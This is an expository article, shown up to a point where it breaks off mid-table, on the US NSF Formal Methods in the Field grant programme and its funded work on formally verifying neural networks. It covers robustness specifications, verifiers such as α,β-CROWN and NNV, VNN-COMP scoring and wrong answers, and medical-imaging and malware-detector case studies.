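# NSF Formal Methods in the Field awards on verifying neural networks and software that uses machine learning

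## The grant programme and its awards on learning systems

Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) was a grant programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computing research. From 2018, it paid specialists in mathematical proof about computer systems to work with researchers in other parts of computing. Some projects concerned communication networks, hardware or operating systems. Others concerned neural networks and systems that use them, such as programs that analyse medical scans, help run power grids or learn how to act by trial and error.

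NSF's programme page, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, defines formal methods broadly as principled approaches, based on logic and mathematics, to specifying, designing, building and verifying systems. In practice, the work consists of stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it.

### What a proof adds to a test

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of a property a system must satisfy. For a sorting program, an engineer can write in one line that, for any list, the output contains the same items as the input in ascending order. Neural networks are harder to specify. A network turns input into output through layers of simple arithmetic with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples. People use networks for tasks such as detecting tumours in images largely because nobody can define mathematically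 which arrays of pixels show a tumour.

Researchers therefore specify something narrower. They choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and ask whether the network f sends every member of X into Y:

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

The commonest property of this form is local robustness, which holds when no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the network's answer. For a classifier, a network that assigns each input to a category, the condition on an image x and a distance ε is

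for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x),

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The property is modest. It leaves open whether the answer at x was right in the first place, and a network that gave the same answer to every image would satisfy it perfectly.

Testing cannot establish that a network classifies every slightly altered version of an image correctly, because there are too many versions to check. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, if each pixel can move by up to two levels either way, it has five possible values (leaving aside those close to pure black or white). The 784 pixels together then give 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, different images. Random sampling can easily miss errors that someone trying to fool the network would look for deliberately. If the network errs on one in a million of the permitted images, a tester who draws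 10,000 of them at random will see no error with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question for the whole set at once. It may report a proof, produce a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Verifiers differ in soundness and completeness, which matter for reading any result in this field. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never gave an answer would be sound. Completeness is harder because the search can become unmanageable as networks get larger, and many useful tools give it up for speed. Their techniques vary so much that, according to *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, a chapter of a Leiden University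 thesis, even researchers find it hard to tell which method suits a given network.

When a network controls something, the specification must also cover behaviour over time. A network that steers an aircraft changes the situation it will face a second later, so a proof about one output at one moment is not enough for a regulator or a passenger. They would want a property such as "from any of these starting positions, the two aircraft never come closer than this distance", which depends on the network, the aircraft's motion and the software between them.

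### The rules and the money

NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* programme included machine learning from its first call, NSF 18-536, which had proposals due on 8 May 2018. The call limited "the field" to four areas: computer networks, cyber-human systems, machine learning, and operating and distributed systems. NSF included machine learning because the complexity of the algorithms and their applications makes correctness hard to ensure. The suggested topics ranged from programming languages and compilers for more robust learning to verification that could give assurances of safety, correctness and fairness. NSF was also interested in using machine learning to improve program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications.

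The programme's defining condition was that every research proposal have at least one lead investigator (a principal investigator or co-PI) from formal methods and at least one from the field, along with a plan for how they would work together. NSF ruled out proposals that advanced mainly one side, applied existing formal methods without new theory, or offered theory without a realistic problem. A project on medical images, for example, had to identify something about them that called for new theory, and could not just run an established verifier on a new collection.

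NSF revised the scheme within months, in solicitation 18-596, with a target date of January 2019. Research projects became Track I, with a lower funding ceiling. A new Track II, Transition to Practice, funded work to turn research prototypes into tools that outsiders could use, and applicants had to name a community or organisation that would adopt the tool early. NSF also added a fifth field, hybrid and dynamical systems, in which digital controllers interact with continuous physical processes, but replaced it with embedded systems a year later. The 2019 rules excluded work aimed at specific vulnerabilities or attacks but allowed work on security as part of a wider effort to ensure correctness. This distinction matters for neural networks because an input altered to fool a classifier is both an attack and a failure of local robustness.

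| Solicitation | Deadline | Track I (research) | Track II (transition to practice) | Track III (education) | Expected funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-536 | May 2018 | About 8 awards, up to $1,000,000 (no separate tracks yet) | None | None | $8 million |
| NSF 18-596 | January 2019 | About 12, up to $750,000 | About 10, up to $100,000 | None | $10 million |
| NSF 22-618 | February 2023 | About 12, up to $750,000 | About 10, up to $100,000 | None | $10 million |
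| NSF 24-509 | February 2024, 2025 and 2026 | About 9, up to $1,000,000 | About 7, up to $150,000 | About 2, up to $250,000 | $10.5 million a year |

In solicitation 22-618, posted in July 2022, NSF opened the programme to other areas of computing, but applicants from a new area had to argue that it did not yet benefit from formal methods. Machine learning remained a priority area. Neural network verification already had an annual contest by then, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), so a new area in a similar position might have struggled to meet that condition. NSF dropped the condition in solicitation 24-509 and opened the programme to any area of computing that could benefit from formal methods.

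The same solicitation raised the ceiling for a research project from $750,000 to $1,000,000 and added the education track, for new course material in formal methods. Twelve projects at the old ceiling and nine at the new one both come to $9 million, so under the 2024 rules NSF expected to fund three fewer research teams for the same money. The extra half million dollars in the annual budget roughly matches the two education awards. Each ceiling applied to a whole project, and universities that applied together divided the money among themselves.

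NSF also wanted the investigators to know one another, and from 2024 it required each research team to send one person from each side to an annual meeting. The programme for one such meeting, the University of Iowa's *Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting* (2024), included discussion groups on artificial intelligence and machine learning, hardware, networking, education and other subjects. Investigators brought posters and summary slides, which are among the plainest accounts of the purpose of several awards.

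### The awards on learning systems

The table lists awards on neural networks, systems that contain them, and agents that learn. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Titles are in italics, and entries without a title describe the award's subject.

| Award | Project | Investigators and institutions | Amount and dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918450 | — | — | — | Publications under the award concern aircraft collision avoidance and neural networks used as controllers |
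| 2124039 | *Scalable and Quantitative Verification for Neural Network Analysis and Design* | Bultan and Ding, University of California, Santa Barbara | $750,000 over four years, announced in 2021 | Measure how robust a network is, as well as whether it is robust |
| 2220401 | *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* | Johnson, Oguz and Ma, Vanderbilt University | — | Specify and verify robustness for networks that outline or generate medical images |
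| 2319242 and 2319243 | Verified neural networks for power systems | Xu, Drexel University; Wang, Illinois Institute of Technology | — | Build the physical laws of the grid into verification and training |
| 2319399 and partner awards, including 2610233 | *Synthesis and Verification of In-Memory Computing Systems* | Ewetz, University of Florida; Jha, Florida International University, later University of Florida; Cady, University at Albany | $197,273 for award 2610233, to 31 August 2027 | Design and verify neural networks that run on error-prone analog chips |
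| 2319500 | Safety of agents that learn | Tripakis and Amato, Northeastern University | — | Combine formal verification with reinforcement learning |

The Santa Barbara award is the most general of these. UCSB's *Bultan and Ding*, the university's notice of the grant, describes a framework for developing dependable networks and lists self-driving cars, criminal justice and medical diagnosis among the settings where failures would matter. The word "quantitative" in the award's title refers to measuring the proportion of a neighbourhood that the network misclassifies. Ordinary local robustness is a yes-or-no test, which a neighbourhood fails whether one point in a trillion is misclassified or half of them are, though few users would regard those results as equally bad. Sampling can estimate the proportion on large networks, but without a sound guarantee. Most methods that give a guarantee do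 not measure the proportion and struggle with networks of realistic size. The project aimed to provide guaranteed measurements at that scale.

The difficulty for the Vanderbilt project was specifying what to verify. Requiring that the answer not change makes sense for a network that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, but less so for segmentation, where the network labels every pixel of an image by organ and a few changed labels at a border may be harmless. In *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) first aimed to develop a framework for stating robustness in segmentation and image synthesis, with methods to infer such specifications automatically. Their second objective was to verify these properties or find violations of them. Vanderbilt University lists Taylor Johnson as principal investigator, with Meiyi Ma and Ipek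 Oguz as co-PIs. Johnson and colleagues also listed help with organising VNN-COMP and tutorials on their verification software, NNV, among the project's wider contributions.

Xu (2024) warned that small disturbances or deliberate attacks could mislead the neural networks that power-grid operators rely on, causing blackouts and economic losses. Voltages and currents obey physical laws, which rule out many of the inputs that a general-purpose verifier would consider. Xu and Wang (2024) planned to add those laws to α,β-CROWN, an existing fast verifier, to train networks in ways that make their robustness easier to certify, and to design networks whose structure follows the layout of the grid. The pairing rule was meant to encourage something close to this, where a fact about the field changes the mathematical problem.

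The in-memory computing project concerns the hardware that runs a neural network. In-memory chips do arithmetic where they store data, which saves energy, but the analog versions represent numbers by physical quantities that drift and vary from device to device. A proof that assumes the network's intended numbers may therefore not hold for the network on the chip. Cady (2024), in *Synthesis and Verification of In-Memory Computing Systems*, named unreliable hardware as the central challenge. According to the abstract in the OpenGrants listing (*Synthesis and Verification of In-Memory Computing Systems using Formal Methods*), the team would fabricate chips to demonstrate its methods. The same listing places Sumit Jha at the University of Florida and gives an award number from a later series than 2319399, so NSF presumably reissued Jha's share after a move from Florida International. The $197,273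 covers only one institution's part, so it gives little idea of the whole project's cost.

Northeastern's award pairs Stavros Tripakis, who works on formal verification, with Christopher Amato, who works on reinforcement learning, the training of agents through rewards. The concern here is an agent's sequence of actions, and one safeguard is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could break a safety specification.

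Award 1918450 is the hardest to describe. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) acknowledges it as an FMitF grant. NSF's publication repository links it to work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and to two annual comparisons of tools that verify neural networks inside control systems. These records are good evidence that the programme paid for research on learning systems through this award, but they are a weak guide to the work originally proposed.

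Three more awards may belong in the table, but they remain unconfirmed. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) acknowledges 2220426 alongside Vanderbilt's 2220401, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds 2220418. Neither report names the programme behind any of these numbers, but that doesn't rule out FMitF, because 2220401 is an FMitF award and is also unlabelled. NSF's repository lists a 2024 comparison of tools for verifying learned controllers under 2220426, which fits the subject but doesn't identify the funding programme. The third award, Sanjit Seshia's 1837132 at Berkeley, has a number from the year of the first call, but other NSF programmes also issued numbers that year. The table may also omit other awards, because a project on embedded systems or networking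 can involve a neural network without mentioning it in the title.

Acknowledgements are also limited evidence of what an award produced. The 2026 competition report lists five NSF grants, the US Air Force, the defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation as supporting the work of a large group of people. A grant number in such a list shows that the grant supported someone involved, but not which results it paid for.

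### The programme's closure

NSF now lists FMitF and its solicitation 24-509 as archived. The last date listed in that solicitation was 17 February 2026, with further deadlines planned every February after that. On the archived calls from 2018, NSF directs readers to 24-509 as the latest version, but it names no successor on 24-509 itself. NSF gives no reason for the closure in these notices.

NSF posted a broader call, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), on 25 July 2025, before that last deadline. It replaced three earlier solicitations, which covered the computing directorate's core programmes, cyber-physical systems, and smart and connected communities, but it did not replace FMitF. One of its eleven programmes, Software and Hardware Foundations, covers the design and verification of software and hardware, and another covers artificial intelligence in cyber-physical systems.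 A project can again receive up to $1,000,000 over four years, from a budget of up to $280 million a year.

A team like Vanderbilt's or Drexel's could therefore still apply to NSF for similar work, but it would compete with the rest of computing research. Future CoRe welcomes proposals that cross disciplines, but it does not require a formal methods specialist to share the project with a specialist in the field of application, and NSF removed the requirement for a collaboration plan.

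## Proofs about single networks and how the tools compare

A network small enough to check by hand is enough to show how the main verification methods work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

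### From intervals to cases

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation. It is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which computes with simple sets that enclose every possible value. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is sound but too loose to settle the question. For y to reach 4, both sums would have to equal 2, which would require x₁ = 2. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it treats the two sums as independent.

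Linear bounds preserve the connection between them. For any z from −2 to 2, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 2)/2, which joins the function's values at the two ends of the range. Putting the line in place of each ReLU gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still not enough. At z = 0 the line gives 1 where the ReLU gives 0, and no straight line that stays above the ReLU over the whole range can give less than 1 there.

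To get the exact answer, the verifier has to split each ReLU into an active case, where the output equals the input, and an inactive case, where the output is zero. Within each combination of cases, the network is a linear formula.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
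| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property holds. SMT solving, an automated search for values that satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic constraints, proves this by contradiction. The solver looks for inputs that satisfy both the network's equations and y > 2.5, and finds that all four cases are impossible. Good solvers also record why a combination failed, so they can skip others that would fail for the same reason. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, combines this kind of search with abstract interpretation, which rules out impossible combinations.

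Two ReLUs give four cases, and each further ReLU can double the number. The networks in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can handle these networks because they don't need to examine most of the cases. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive, or always negative, over the region being checked, that ReLU is stable and needs no split. More ReLUs are stable over small regions, which is one reason researchers usually try to prove robustness only against small changes. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with fewer stable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

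### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds with splitting

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Drexel's power-grid project builds on, uses a scheme called branch and bound. It first computes linear bounds for the whole region and splits a ReLU only if they fail to settle the property. In the example, it might split h₁ first. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the line above h₂ gives y ≤ 2, so that half needs no more work. Where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits h₂ too and gets 2 in both parts. It finishes with three cases instead of four. In a large network, settling one case early can make billions of others unnecessary.

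The α in the name refers to the slope of the lower bounds. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. Suppose the goal is to prove that y never falls below −0.5. A slope of 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, which is too weak, but a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is enough. α,β-CROWN adjusts all the slopes in a network together by gradient ascent, which makes small repeated improvements, much like the method used to train networks.

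The β refers to the conditions that define each case. When both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁, which could be as low as −2 over the whole square. But this case covers only points where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, and adding the two conditions gives 2x₁ > 0. β-CROWN uses the same gradient method to find how much weight to give each condition (here, 1 for both). These calculations are mostly multiplications of large arrays of numbers, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

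Later versions reduce the number of cases further. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) records that in 2024 the developers added a way to derive new constraints from cases already proved. In 2025 they added a method for cutting away parts of the region that need no further search, which reduced running time by more than half on one type of control problem. The order of the splits also matters. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for adding lookahead to any branch-and-bound verifier, so that it tries out candidate splits before committing to one. The paper shows that FSB, one of the best existing rules for choosing a split, is a special case of this method.

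### How NNV carries sets through a network

Vanderbilt's NNV performs reachability analysis: it computes a set containing every output that the network can produce from the given inputs. It represents the values at each layer as a star set, which has the form

{c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ : Pa ≤ q}.

Here c is the centre, the v's are directions, and the linear constraints Pa ≤ q limit how far a point can lie along each direction. The example's input square is a star with its centre at the origin, directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both a's between −1 and 1. NNV applies the first layer's additions by changing only the directions, to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The square becomes a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The point (2, 2), which caused the loose interval bound, lies outside the diamond.

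The ReLUs are harder. In its exact mode, NNV cuts the diamond in two where x₁ + x₂ = 0, keeps the positive part and maps the negative part to zero. Doing the same for x₁ − x₂ leaves four stars, and the largest y in any of them is 2. The result is exact, but the number of stars can double with each ReLU, just as the number of cases did. In its enclosing mode, NNV keeps a single star and adds a variable for each ReLU's output, constrained to lie on or above the ReLU and on or below the line (z + 2)/2. The largest y in that star is 3, the same as the linear bound. When a property fails, the exact mode can also produce the complete set of inputs that violate it.

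For the 2025 competition, the Vanderbilt team had NNV first check sample inputs for counterexamples, then compute loose enclosures, then tighter ones, and run the exact analysis where possible. For large networks, they also added a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that estimates error limits from samples. Kaulen and colleagues note that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

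### How often a property fails

The property y ≤ 1 is false in the example, and an ordinary verifier would return one counterexample and stop. Quantitative verification, the subject of the Santa Barbara award, computes the share of inputs that violate the property. Here that share follows from the table of cases. The input square has an area of 4. The region where y > 1 has an area of 3/4 in the case where both ReLUs are active and 1/4 in each of the two cases where only one is. The total is 5/4, so the property fails on 5/16 of the square, or 31.25%.

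Sampling gives nearly the same answer without any geometry. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate would be within one percentage point of the truth about 97% of the time. A larger network takes longer to run on each input but does not need more samples for the same accuracy. The estimate is not guaranteed, however, because random samples can miss rare failures.

A symbolic method can prove limits on the share. Interval arithmetic on each of the square's two left quarters proves that y never exceeds 1 there, so the share is at most 1/2. In the block where x₁ is between 1/2 and 1 and x₂ is between −1/2 and 1/2, both ReLUs are active and y = 2x₁, which is above 1 everywhere except at the block's left edge. That block is 1/8 of the square, so the share is between 1/8 and 1/2. Smaller blocks narrow the gap, but their number grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each pixel's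 range in half in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ blocks.

*The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, a four-page paper from the Santa Barbara project, describes the same trade-off and calls for research to overcome the limitations of both approaches. It also argues that in many real settings the robustness requirement is not clear-cut, so users need to compare the robustness of several models. *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, from the same award, proposes building a variety of tools to measure robustness. Neither paper's abstract gives a network size or a measured result, so they are better evidence of the project's aims than of its progress.

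### The competition and its scoring

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, is the main source of evidence for comparing yes-or-no verifiers. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in one benchmark normally total at most six hours. Since 2021 all teams have had to use the same file formats for networks and properties. Tool developers and others propose benchmarks, which enter the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for them.

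A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Without this step, the safeNLP benchmark would dominate the overall scores, because it supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 questions in the 2025 regular track, all about very small networks.

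The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The 2025 scores below were calculated with a small tolerance for checking counterexamples.

| Tool | Main technique | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2025 errors, exact check | 2025 errors, small tolerance | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | 2026 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
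| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, star sets and splitting | — | — | — | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| PyRAT | Abstract interpretation | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| CORA | Reachability analysis | 954.6 | 2 | 20 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.8 | 0 | 0 | 489.3 | 58 |
| NNV | Star sets, with a probabilistic option | 697.3 | 0 | 19 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
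| SobolBox | Sampling | 529.0 | 55 | 437 | 450.8 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN has won each of the last three competitions. In 2025 it solved 2,575 questions, or 95%, and with the small tolerance it had the top score on every benchmark in the regular track. The order behind it is less stable. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024 and second in 2025. Vibecheck, second in 2026, is the work of Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University, who built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It came within 3% of the score of a verifier whose underlying research goes back to 2018.

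### Wrong answers

Nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance, so a tool loses points for a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2025, it turned out that a counterexample could be valid on one computer and invalid on another, because tiny rounding differences could change whether the input violated the property. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on their own machines with no tolerance. The other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

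The results with the tolerance are more believable. Under the exact check, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples. With only 1,080 questions, at least 362 of these answers contradict each other. SobolBox draws conclusions from sampled inputs, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. CORA and NeuralSAT use sound algorithms, but they received credit for 18 and 12 proofs on SoundnessBench, a set of 50 properties that are all false by design. Allowing the tolerance raised their error counts by the same amounts.

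NNV had a similar problem on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Under the exact check it had the top score, with 190 proofs on 200 questions. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs were wrong and its CIFAR-100 score fell to zero. NNV's probabilistic method is the likely cause, although Kaulen and colleagues do not say which method produced these answers. An error rate of 10% may be acceptable in a statistical estimate, but not in a result that a user will read as a proof.

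Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample must now satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools on the basis of that counterexample. They acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks run on rounded ones. The 2026 error counts also include counterexamples that failed the check, which are less serious than false proofs. The newcomer Agate had 955 errors, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

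A better remedy would be for each tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. For the example network, the table of four cases would be enough as a proof. The organisers call producing such proofs a longer-term goal.

### Who paid

The 2025 and 2026 reports acknowledge the same NSF grants, including Vanderbilt's FMitF award, and the same other public funders. The French research institute CEA-List and the software company MathWorks paid for the computing in 2025, and MathWorks and SafeIntelligence paid for it in 2026. This funding does not make α,β-CROWN's wins a product of FMitF. Kaidi Xu, who leads Drexel's part of the power-grid award, was on the tool's 2024 team, but its core algorithms date from 2018 to 2022 and the award's number is from 2023.

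### The limits of scale

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties in this benchmark and found a counterexample to the other, and in 2026 it proved all 18. Some properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes across the whole image. Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

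The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the design used in language models, have more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. With brightness changes of at most 1/255 of the full range, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties on them in 2025 and 123 in 2026. The benchmark's designers had already removed the easiest questions, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

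They had also removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect. In 2026 ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, although it came tenth overall and made ten errors on other benchmarks. The proofs may be correct, but the competition offers little way to check them. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team had found that Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, was unsound on these same transformers. Brix and colleagues trace the fault to a commercial optimiser that Marabou relied on, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

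Progress on small networks has been much clearer. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. When researchers first studied them, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 verification problems about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One 2026 benchmark includes a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% are both correctly classified and robust to changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. About 5% of 60,000 proof attempts on six networks trained this way still ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

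The benchmark closest to language models is safeNLP, which includes tasks such as detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes, and the verifier checks a box of values around each sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these checks in 2025, but the proofs cover only the small classifier and do not guarantee that the language model will place a new paraphrase inside the box.

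## Case studies in medicine, malware detection, power grids and analog chips

VNN-COMP gives entrants every property they have to verify, but in a hospital or a power company, someone first has to decide which input changes a proof should cover and which output changes count as failures. The results below depend on those choices at least as much as on the verifier.

### Segmenting medical images

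A segmentation network that outlines the lungs in a 512-by-512 image labels each of the image's 262,144 pixels. Researchers at Vanderbilt assess each pixel separately and report the percentage that are robust, because a few changed labels at an organ's border may be harmless.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) call a pixel robust if its label stays the same under every permitted alteration of the image, and non-robust if every alteration changes it. If only some alterations change the label, the pixel is classed as unknown, although an ordinary verifier would report a counterexample. The percentage of robust pixels also gives every pixel equal weight, so a hundred wrong pixels scattered along the edge of a lung count the same as a hundred that together hide a tumour.

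Their guarantees are statistical. For each image, they run the network on about 4,000 randomly altered copies and build a shape that encloses the outputs. For each of 8,000 more copies, they then measure the largest (scaled) distance by which any output falls outside the shape. Finally, they widen the shape by the second-largest of these distances, which leaves at most one of the 8,000 copies outside it. If the widened shape still missed more than one altered image in 1,000, about eight or more copies should have fallen outside it, and the probability of finding at most one is about 0.3%. This gives 99.7% confidence that the shape covers at least 99.9% of the altered images.

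The method uses the largest distance over all outputs, so one statement covers the whole image. If each pixel were tested separately, the chances of error would add up, and keeping the total below one in 1,000 would require an error rate below four in a billion per pixel. An earlier version by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, built the shape with a small trained network but ran out of memory when many pixels could change.

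The 2025 tests included a lung X-ray network with 14.8 million parameters and a retinal-scan network with 5.5 million, with average running times of 5.6 and 9.8 minutes respectively. Hashemi and colleagues plot the share of robust pixels for these networks, averaged over 200 images, as curves. They give exact figures for a comparison on photographs of city streets, where a simpler version of their method left less than 0.1% of pixels undecided. Two earlier methods, which average a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, left between 5% and 39%. The earlier methods' guarantees cover every alteration within a stated distance but apply only to the averaged network, while the newer method's guarantee applies to the original network but covers only alterations drawn at random.

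All three investigators on award 2220401 co-wrote the paper, but whether the award paid for it is unconfirmed. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) do name the award in *NNV3*. They added the group's statistical approach to NNV and list lung X-rays among its uses, because exact verification cannot handle segmentation at that scale.

In a 2024 project poster, Johnson and colleagues announced worst-case guarantees for medical segmentation networks. They described the work as the first of its kind and said it extended to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans. The poster gives no network sizes, numbers of scans or success rates, so the claim is hard to assess. For three-dimensional data, Tumlin and colleagues report a test on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. At each of three noise levels, the verification tool NNV proved the network robust on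 7 of 10 videos and left the other 3 undecided. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, Stuart (2025) found that a straightforward version of set-based verification scales poorly on three-dimensional scans.

### Pixel noise and brightness

Local robustness checks usually let each pixel change independently, but a change in X-ray exposure changes all the pixels together. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam compared the two kinds of change in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, using images of 28 by 28 pixels. They trained two small networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and two to sort skin lesions into seven classes, then used Marabou and α,β-CROWN to check 20 correctly classified images in each setting. Both authors work at Vanderbilt, but they name no funder, so there is no basis for crediting the study to the medical imaging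 award.

Of 640 runs, 416 ended in a proof, 145 in a counterexample and 79 without an answer, although the counts in the paper's comparison of Marabou and α,β-CROWN add up to 406, 160 and 74. α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of the 71 cases that Marabou had not resolved after two minutes.

For one of the chest X-ray networks, the tools found 23 counterexamples under brightness changes and only one under noise. The brightness changes were larger, at 5/255 and 10/255 of the full range, compared with 1/255 to 5/255 for noise, and 19 of the 23 counterexamples came from the 10/255 change. At equal sizes, brightness changes cannot be more dangerous than noise, because a noise limit of 5/255 already permits adding 5/255 to every pixel. A proof against noise therefore also covers brightness changes of the same size.

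The argument for a brightness specification is that it matches what happens in a clinic. A network may fail against noise that no scanner produces but withstand every realistic change in exposure, and only the narrower brightness property would show this. In principle it should also be easier to check, because a single number describes the whole change and a verifier could treat the network as having one input instead of 784. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam found more undecided cases under brightness, but this may be because the shifts were larger. They also note that most standard tools expect separate limits for each pixel.

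Verivital's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from the Vanderbilt laboratory behind NNV, covers three realistic changes to an image: sensor noise, smooth variations in brightness across an MRI scan, and gamma correction, which changes contrast by raising each pixel's value to a power. In each case the code computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take, then lets every pixel vary independently between them. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.5 and the power lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A real gamma correction would keep the two equal, but the verifier lets each vary between about 0.47 and 0.54, so it also considers images in which they differ by 0.07. A proof still covers every real correction, but if the proof fails, the cause may be an image that no scanner could produce.

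### Malware detection

Small changes are harder to interpret in software, where altering one byte can stop a program from working. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) verified two kinds of malware detector with NNV and nnenum. NSF's repository links the paper to awards 2220401 and 2220426, and the authors also acknowledge DARPA, the Air Force and a defence fellowship. Malware detection has little to do with medical imaging, which suggests the Vanderbilt award supported the group's verification work more widely.

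The first kind of detector uses 2,381 measurements of a program, such as its size and the number of libraries it imports, to classify it as malicious or not. Robinette and colleagues trained three small networks, each about 99% accurate. For each of 100 randomly chosen programs, they checked whether changing the measurements by up to a stated percentage of their usual range could change the classification. The table gives the number of programs for which nnenum proved that the classification could not change.

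| Measurements allowed to change | Largest change | No hidden layer | 4 hidden units | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
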